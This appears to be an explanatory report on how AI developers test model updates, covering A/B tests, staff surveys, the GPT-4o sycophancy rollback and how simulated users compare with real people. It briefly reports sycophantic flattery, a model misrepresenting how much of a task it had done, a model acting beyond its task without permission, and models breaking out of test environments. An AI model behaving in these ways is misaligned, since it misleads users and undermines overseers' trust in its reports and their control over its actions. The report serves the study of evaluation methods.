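In an A/B test, companies randomly assign users to one of two versions of a model, so that a difference in the results should come from the model rather than the users. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users after its safety checks. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

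A/B tests are good at detecting small changes that affect many people, but they can easily miss severe changes that affect few. Suppose 100,000 people in each group rate one reply, and about 80 per cent give a thumbs-up. Chance can produce a difference of 0.35 percentage points between the groups. A fault that changes one rating in every thousand from thumbs-up to thumbs-down lowers the thumbs-up rate by only 0.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance, though some of the affected replies may be dangerous. Even with 1.2 million ratings in each group, the test would have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fault.

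Adding users to a trial won't help if the company measures the wrong thing. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets bad advice about leaving a job may like the answer today and regret it in three months, after the trial has ended. Return visits are also ambiguous, since people may come back every day because the chatbot helps them or because they can't stop using it.

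A developer can learn more from an A/B test by examining the conversations as well as the ratings. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the last week of January 2026, it used AI judges to look for particular faults in conversations that users had rated or harm classifiers had flagged. Users persuaded Opus 4.6 to cross its ethical limits less often than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much of a task it had completed. Ratings alone could easily miss the second fault, since a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to complain. That finding is uncertain, because when Anthropic had both models answer again in older conversations that had gone wrong, Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same fault.

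In an opt-in alpha test, volunteers use an unfinished version of a chatbot and tell the developer what they think of it. Unlike users who only click thumbs-down, they can explain what bothers them. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and without a randomly chosen comparison group, the developer can't easily tell whether their complaints are about the new version or chatbots in general.

Early-access partners are usually organisations that try a model on their own work before others can buy it. Anthropic gave early versions of Opus 4.6 to a small set of customers, who mainly tested its capability and ease of use. They also reported that the model was surprisingly thorough and resourceful, sometimes in ways they did not want, and that it occasionally switched languages without warning. The first complaint fits what Anthropic's own staff had seen, so the behaviour is less likely to have come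 from a peculiarity of Anthropic's systems. Partners have little reason to look for harm to people outside their business, so a developer that wants to know about such harm has to ask them to look for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each one, engineers tried many small changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

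One of these changes was the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

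The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results, which would mean that OpenAI's problem was partly one of record-keeping.

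OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's attitude, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress. A sycophancy test was feasible at the time, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

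OpenAI launched the update despite a few experts' unease because the trial data showed that users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's flattery was absurd. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI went back to the previous version within days.

That previous version, known internally as GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. This points to another weakness of A/B tests, which compare a new version with the current one, presumably GG in this case, and can't reveal a fault that both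 versions share.

Nobody has shown how much harm the April update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Most of the cases can't confidently be blamed on the update, because it was public for only a few days and earlier versions had similar faults.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It could make that decision based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an opt-in alpha phase. An alpha phase might well have helped in April, since the most vocal users disliked HH immediately, and such users are the most likely to volunteer.

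### What became of the promise

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. The people deciding on the next launch still had a strong reason to prefer the version that users returned to, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise.

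In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex because of the model's behaviour. Internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond its task without permission and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

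Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The model might have done well in A/B tests, because many users want the job done without answering questions along the way.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI now lets bad behaviour stop a launch. Deception was on its list of blocking concerns in 2025, but before that its tests for deception could seldom block a release. The decision is weaker evidence that testers' impressions could stop a launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. OpenAI therefore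 had test results to cite, which it lacked in April 2025. It was also under heavy public scrutiny after other models had broken out of their test environments that summer. A clearer case would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because experts were uneasy even though every test result was good, but a company would have little reason to publicise that.

### Asking staff whether a model could do their job

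Anthropic also uses its employees' opinions to judge how capable a model is. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards once a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests, but by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the limits of those tests, so the company added a staff survey.

Eighteen technical employees took part, most of them among Anthropic's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic had decided in advance to count the survey as evidence against full automation if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. The median was a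 100 per cent improvement, or double the output, while a few very high estimates raised the mean to 220 per cent. Two people called the model a near-complete replacement, with serious caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Opus 4.6 and deliberately included some who were not heavy users. Heavy users know a model better, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. The median estimate stayed at 100 per cent and the mean fell to 152 per cent, with answers ranging from 30 to 700 per cent. Anthropic set no fixed rule this time. It asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

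Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their answers were hard to reconcile, such as saying the model could replace a researcher but doubting that it could manage a week-long task even with help. After these conversations, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said its case against full automation was weaker than for any earlier model, and prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

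METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined this survey in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Its main objection was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 per cent, so an employee who saw a 40 per cent chance and one who saw almost none would give the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write any number.

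METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, given its experience with randomised trials of software developers. It was especially sceptical of guesses by people who had not used a model for long about what it might do with better tools. Surveying more employees would not correct a mistake that most of them share.

METR considered the other flaws less serious. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether the stricter safety level applied, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up conversations, but it had only summaries of them. It also learned that one of the five people never directly gave a revised answer, so the phrase "none of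 the participants" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The small sample matters too, although METR rated it a minor problem. The 16 were not a random sample, but even if they had been randomly chosen from a large staff and had all said no, as many as 17 per cent of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that only 11 of the 16 respondents had given a clear answer at first, and that groupthink and professional pressure could affect an internal survey. Employees have a stake in their company's success, so they may lean towards "no" because a "yes" could bring it extra work and delay. Some may lean towards "yes" because people who build a technology can overrate it. The published answers don't show which bias was stronger.

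METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic also had better evidence than opinions in its records of internal use, which contained many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that a new researcher would have found straightforward.

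Anthropic continued the surveys with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One of 18 participants thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, well below the limit of half that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also gave examples of how the model fell short of its research staff. Outsiders can assess these examples more easily than a count of opinions.

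These employees were at least a sensible group to ask, because the question was about their own jobs. The same survey would be almost useless for finding out whether a model frightens patients or misleads teenagers.

### Weighing a staff concern against a good A/B test

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a favourable trial should reassure a company. Suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault. Staff raise a concern about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. Users in A/B tests prefer the new version for 70 per cent of the faulty updates and 80 per cent of the sound ones.

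Out of 2,000 updates, 100 are faulty and 1,900 are sound. Staff raise a concern about 60 of the faulty ones and 285 of the sound ones, so an update that worries them has a 60 in 345 chance of being faulty, or about 17 per cent. A/B tests then favour 42 of those 60 and 228 of those 285. The probability of a fault after both results is

(0.05 × 0.60 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.021 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 16 per cent.

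The favourable A/B result has barely changed the odds of a fault. A staff concern is four times as likely for a faulty update as for a sound one (0.60 ÷ 0.15), so it multiplies those odds by four. A favourable A/B test is almost as likely for a faulty update as for a sound one (0.70 ÷ 0.80), so it multiplies them by only 0.875. Even if the trial involved many thousands of users and only a few employees raised the concern, a large sample can't make up for a measurement that hardly differs between faulty and sound updates.

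An update with a 16 per cent chance of a fault is probably sound. There are 228 sound updates for every 42 faulty ones in this position, so waiting still makes sense if a faulty launch does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a needless delay, provided that the company would find the fault in the meantime. That threshold seems easy to meet for a product with hundreds of millions of users and a delay of a week or two.

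The best choice is usually to run another test aimed at the suspected fault. If this test catches 90 per cent of faulty updates and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones, the probability of a fault falls to 2 per cent after a pass and rises to 62 per cent after a failure. In April 2025, a test for sycophancy could have served this purpose.

The calculation assumes that the signals are independent given whether the update is faulty, meaning that among faulty updates, those that worry staff do as well with users as the rest, and the same holds among sound ones. This was probably false for GPT-4o, where the flattery that bothered the testers was also what users enjoyed. If users prefer 95 per cent of the faulty updates that staff have flagged, instead of 70 per cent, the probability of a fault rises to 57 in 285, or 20 per cent, and the favourable trial becomes slight evidence of a fault.

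### Recording and weighing a vague concern

Testers should write down their impressions before they talk to one another or see the A/B results, so that the first confident opinion doesn't influence the rest. If the rates in the example applied to individual testers, two independent concerns would raise the probability of a fault from 5 to 46 per cent, but a second concern that merely repeated the first would provide no further evidence.

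A tester can start a record with "it feels off." They should save the conversations that caused the feeling and a few that did not, note the exact model version, and describe how the previous version handled the same prompts. They should also guess what harm could result, for example that someone in a manic episode might act on the model's praise. A wrong guess does little damage, and it gives colleagues something to test.

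A blind comparison can then measure the impression. Colleagues read pairs of replies, one from each version and in random order, and choose the more flattering one. If they pick the new version in 16 of 20 pairs, luck is a poor explanation, since guessing would produce 16 or more only about 0.6 per cent of the time. If they pick it in 11, the concern may have come from a few odd conversations, or the fault may appear only in long ones, which would need a different comparison.

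Before the A/B test starts, the developer should write down what result would count against the concern. If the concern is flattery, a higher approval rating should not count, because a flattering model would get one too. The developer would learn more by sampling conversations in which users describe a risky plan and checking how often each version objects.

One named person should have to answer each concern in writing before launch. That person should have the power to delay the launch, and their bonus or reputation should not depend on its date. If the company launches despite a concern, it should record why, and which complaints or behaviour after release would lead to a rollback.

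Developers should also record staff concerns that proved unfounded. The rates of 60 and 15 per cent in the example are invented, and a developer can learn its own rates only by recording how often staff worried about both the updates that later proved sound and those that did not. This will take a long time if a model has only five major updates in a year, as GPT-4o did, so it makes sense to include smaller changes and candidates that the developer rejected.

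## Simulated users and how to check them against real people

Simulated users don't need to be paid and can bring the same problem to every new version of a chatbot. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank could run 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes on average. It is harder to establish whether the results hold for real customers. Several research teams have tested this by giving people and simulated users the same tasks.

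### Building a simulated user

A popular public test set called τ-bench measures how well an AI agent handles customers of an airline or an online shop. Each simulated customer has a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and some facts that the agent can't see. The agent has a database and a set of company rules. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes how the customer is also told to reveal information gradually, make nothing up, and send a stop signal once the goal is met. The customer can't change its mind about wanting the flight.

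Many simulated users also have a persona, a description of who they are. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), Wang, Geng and colleagues used GPT-4 to write profiles with nine attributes, including age, occupation, personality and spending habits. The simulated users planned trips, meals, presents and courses of study with an AI assistant. After each reply, the researchers' program prompted the simulated user to decide whether to end the conversation.

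Personas are less useful than they look, because a description such as "55-year-old school counsellor" doesn't specify whether she writes in fragments or corrects an assistant's mistakes. The model simulating her has to guess, and may fall back on a stereotype. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a user's behaviour separately from the task. Its method generates the description from a real conversation, has a simulator act on it, and compares the new conversation with the original. A model then uses the differences to improve the description. Ten rounds of this raised the average fidelity score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, although another language model assigned the scores.

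The developer also has to decide what the simulated user knows. A patient with a headache may not realise that a stiff neck matters. If the simulator's instructions list the stiff neck among the symptoms, the simulated patient will probably mention it, so the test won't show whether the chatbot would have asked.

The simplest way to simulate a user is to give an ordinary chatbot model written instructions. But companies train these models to be helpful and patient, which makes them poorly suited to playing an annoyed customer. The alternative is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. UserLM-8B, for example, was trained on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots.

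During a test, a program passes messages between the simulated user and the system. Each receives the conversation so far but not the other's instructions. If the system uses tools, the developer can supply invented results, so that an agent can cancel a bank card in the test without affecting a real account. At Nubank these results had to be consistent, so a card's status could not change between two lookups unless the agent had acted on the card. The test did not use the bank's real software, so it would not have revealed any faults there.

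Developers can score the conversation in several ways. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. An AI judge can read the transcript and answer a narrower question, such as whether the agent transferred the customer to a human unnecessarily. The simulated user can also fill in a satisfaction survey. A score can be wrong because the simulator behaved unrealistically or because the judge misread the transcript, and a developer has to check for each error separately.

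### Searching for dangerous behaviour

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, applies the same idea to safety. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a company's AI assistant finding evidence of fraud in the accounts. A model called the auditor turns this into a conversation with the target model. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target uses. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different message. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy, so researchers know which transcripts to read first.

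Petri's auditor doesn't have to resemble a typical user, as long as a person could plausibly create the same situation. Researchers can use Petri to find failures, but they need public chat data or replays of real conversations to estimate how common those failures are. Evaluation awareness may also affect the results, because Petri's conversations can look artificial to the model under test.

### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

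In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 adults online to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants covered all the tasks, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

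The models were much easier to deal with than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, against 15.3 per cent for people. Only 1 per cent of its messages were short, against 29 per cent of people's. People gave less information at a time and complained more sharply when the agent got something wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people but in as many as 77.8 per cent with one of the simulators. A developer who relied on that simulator would have underestimated the failure rate by more than a third.

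The researchers scored each habit with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* is the human value,

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*).

Equal values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its rate of short messages scores 7. A simulator that is twice as polite as people and one that is half as polite both score 67, because the direction of an error doesn't affect the score.

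Averages of these scores form the first four parts of the User-Sim Index: communication style, the amount of information in each message, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and took the gap between the two rates at each level. They averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100 per cent. The sixth part measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's. The index is the plain average of all six parts.

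DeepSeek-V3.1 came first among the simulators:

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information in each message | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The calculation is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) ÷ 6 = 456.2 ÷ 6 = 76.0. The score for communication style, 45.1, is far below the other five. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 would score 82.2, and style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the model and people. This weakness may matter little when testing whether an agent applies refund rules correctly, but it matters a great deal when testing whether an agent can work out what a curt or muddled customer wants.

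Better models were reliably better simulators only within OpenAI's GPT series. The four models trained to act as users or to sound human did worse than most of the others, with scores from 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt using what they had learned, some of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

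The scoring was unreliable too. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter than people about whether it had completed the task. The results of τ-bench's automatic check differed from people's judgments even more. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People aren't always right about this, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. But a developer should know whether its score measures compliance with the rules or customer satisfaction.

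The participants, mostly English speakers in the United States, were also only pretending to be customers, so they may have been more patient than someone who had really lost a booking. If so, the true gap is wider than the one Zhou and colleagues measured.

### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

An agent's score can change when only the simulator changes. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-4o completed 67.0 per cent of τ-bench's retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator and its agent at the same time could easily mistake this difference of almost 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

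The researchers also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of its five attempts with a simulated customer the agent had completed, from none to all five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50 per cent by design. With Americans it was 45.2 per cent. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The success rate with people was 30.8 per cent on tasks the agent had never completed with simulated customers, and 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed with them three times in five.

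Some of this error may come from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five still has a 33 per cent chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), so it may have failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. But this is a poor explanation for differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew from the same set of tasks.

The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American English. The simulator's average of 50 per cent was close to the first figure but more than 10 points above the second. Across difficulty levels, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's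 success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively, although only 22 older speakers of African American English took part.

For the other countries, the researchers could recruit only people aged 18 to 34. Within that age group, the simulator's calibration was worst for speakers of African American English and for Indians, with an average gap of 18.9 points for both, versus 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Kenyans and Nigerians fell in between. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries, so the larger gap for Indians is better evidence of a bad simulator than of an agent that serves them badly.

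Simulated conversations can also lead a developer to fix the wrong things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but 24.5 per cent of those with people. In most of the other failures with people, the customer had misunderstood something, been vague or followed the instructions only in part. A good agent should be able to help such customers, but a developer who read only simulated conversations would see fewer of them.

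### People who lose interest, and people who differ

In both studies the researchers gave participants a goal, so nobody could lose interest as a real customer might. Chen avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real exchange so far and asked for the customer's next message. Another model placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

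The simulator overstated customers' interest in buying by an average of only 0.09 steps for those who eventually bought, but by 0.40 steps for those who did not. Non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but in only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of the simulated replies came from customers considering the purchase, compared with 45 per cent of the real ones. A company that developed its sales agent with this simulator would probably conclude that pushy tactics work.

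Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. Its average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem. However, even a perfect simulator would show some of this difference, because it sees only the conversation so far, while real customers also know how much they want to buy. A developer could specify this in the simulator's instructions, and make some customers determined to leave. Chen's results also come from one company and rely on a model to judge people's motives, though a second model produced a similar pattern.

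Simulated users that give up too rarely could be dangerous in tests of how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as the mental health tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. A real person in a crisis may hint at it once, receive a clumsy answer and stop writing. A simulated user that keeps explaining the problem gives the chatbot several more chances to respond well. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to clinical or open-ended social conversations. Researchers can't ethically put people in a crisis to test this, but clinicians could compare simulated conversations with real ones that patients have agreed to share.

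Averages can also conceal a lack of variety. If half of all customers are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that makes everyone moderately talkative may match the average without resembling any real customer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem using coding and writing conversations from WildChat. A model extracted the user's goal from each real conversation, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals. The researchers described each user's behaviour, sorted similar descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

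The main measure of the difference is zero when the two distributions are identical. For coding, it was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best simulator. For writing, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411. The best simulator for writing was UserLM-8B, but it had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test. Combining two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than using either alone, so developers have good reason to use more than one.

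The HumanLM-opinion simulator did almost as well as the best simulator on coding, but it scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index in the Carnegie Mellon study. Playing an airline customer with a detailed script differs from asking for help with code, and the researchers measured different things. A good result on one task is therefore little reason to trust a simulator on another.

Wang and colleagues compared planning conversations from 146 people with those from simulated users. People were more likely to work step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at once, except when choosing presents. The two groups found the conversations similarly useful and were similar in whether they explored one idea deeply or several broadly. Some of the differences may come from the assistants rather than the users, because the people talked to several companies' models and the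 simulated users only to OpenAI's.

### Trials in medicine and biology

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

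The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models on average named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing a response, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

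Information got lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, often because participants had given them too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of these participants supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, participants often failed to include it in their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

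The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, running ten conversations for each scenario and model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations and chose the right response in 57.3 per cent. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

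A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios would give people the most trouble, but this one barely did. When simulated patients were 10 points more accurate at choosing a response in one scenario than in another, people were only about 2 to 3 points more accurate, depending on the model. Simulated patients' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to people's. Scores on medical licensing exam questions did not predict people's accuracy any better.

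Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they used are now far behind the best ones. Their percentages shouldn't be quoted as the performance of current chatbots, which may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Current simulators may be better too, although the Carnegie Mellon results suggest that more capable models don't automatically make better simulators. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's symptoms. Someone actually in pain might describe it better, or be too frightened to think clearly.

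The trial is still a strong reason to test such products on people. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, compares this testing with the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass. A company can run a small trial for each major release, because each participant needs only a written scenario and an hour or less.

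A 2026 biology trial measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work that could be misused. Some of the 153 participants had access to language models, and the rest had only the internet. About four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five of the others (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse, and with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025. Still, the trial shows that a model's knowledge of biology isn't enough to estimate what a beginner will achieve in the laboratory.

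### Screening new versions with simulated customers

The best argument for simulated users is that developers often need only a ranking. A company with 30 possible versions of an agent can't try them all on customers. A simulation that identifies the three most promising is accurate enough, even if it overstates every success rate by 10 points.

Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated conversations with real ones for four versions of an agent that helped Nubank's customers with card deliveries. They used AI judges to look for five faults in 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones per version. The average failure scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.74. The best and worst versions were the same in both rankings, but the middle two were swapped.

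This is weak evidence because it covers only four versions. Two unrelated sets of four numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.74 about 13 per cent of the time, and a random ranking would get both the best and the worst right one time in twelve. The rankings also depended on the simulator. The researchers used a commercial product called Snowglobe, which plans a range of customers and situations in advance. When they simply prompted a language model to play the customers instead, the best version came last.

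The simulated customers also wrote far too much. Of the real customers, 89.0 per cent wrote no more than 50 words in the whole conversation, compared with 22.4 per cent of the simulated ones. When seven of the bank's experts were shown 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, they correctly identified 84 per cent of the real ones and 70 per cent of the simulated ones. So some of Snowglobe's conversations could pass as real, even though the set as a whole was quite unlike the bank's usual traffic.

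The bank then used simulation to develop a new agent that could handle more kinds of card request. The version it chose made unnecessary transfers to human staff in 16.0 per cent of simulated conversations, down from 22.4 per cent for the first version. In an A/B test against the old card-delivery agent, the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking for a human rose by 4.9 percentage points, and satisfaction improved greatly. But the new agent could also do more than the old one, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from simulation.

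A later trial was a more direct test. The bank had simulated over 16,000 conversations to compare 29 configurations of the agent, and chose one based on Qwen3.5, a model whose weights are public. In simulation, this model failed to retrieve information much more often than the existing one, so the engineers rewrote its instructions before trying it on customers. The share of customers who needed no human help then rose by another 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

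Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Snowglobe, and the others work for the bank. The successes they report also don't include any versions that simulation wrongly rejected, because the bank never tried rejected versions on customers. The bank could estimate how many good versions it was losing by occasionally testing a rejected one in a small, closely watched trial.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

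Checking simulated users should start with the claim the developer wants to make. "This agent is better than the last one at handling refunds" needs a less realistic simulator than "92 per cent of our customers will get the right refund." The developer should also write down which users the claim covers, including their languages, dialects, ages and knowledge of the subject.

The developer then needs conversations in which people from those groups use the system, or attempt realistic tasks with it if it is unreleased. The developer can use half of these conversations to improve the simulator, but should set the other half aside until the final check. Otherwise the simulator may just learn to imitate the people it is later tested against.

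The developer should run at least two simulators based on different companies' models and compare each with real people on the same tasks. It should look separately at how they write, what information they volunteer, how they react to mistakes and when they give up. It should compare the spread as well as the average, and check the results for each group of users. AI judges should also be checked against human labels, as in red teaming.

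A few hundred conversations with real people can be enough to check a simulator. Suppose an agent succeeds 64 per cent of the time with people and 74 per cent with a simulator. A developer needs about 330 conversations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Simulated conversations are cheap, and if the developer runs thousands of them, it needs fewer than 200 with people. It needs that many for each group of users it wants to check. Confirming with people that one agent is 5 percentage points better than another takes about 1,400 conversations per agent, so small differences are best left to an A/B test after the safety checks.

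What the developer can claim depends on how far it has gone:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
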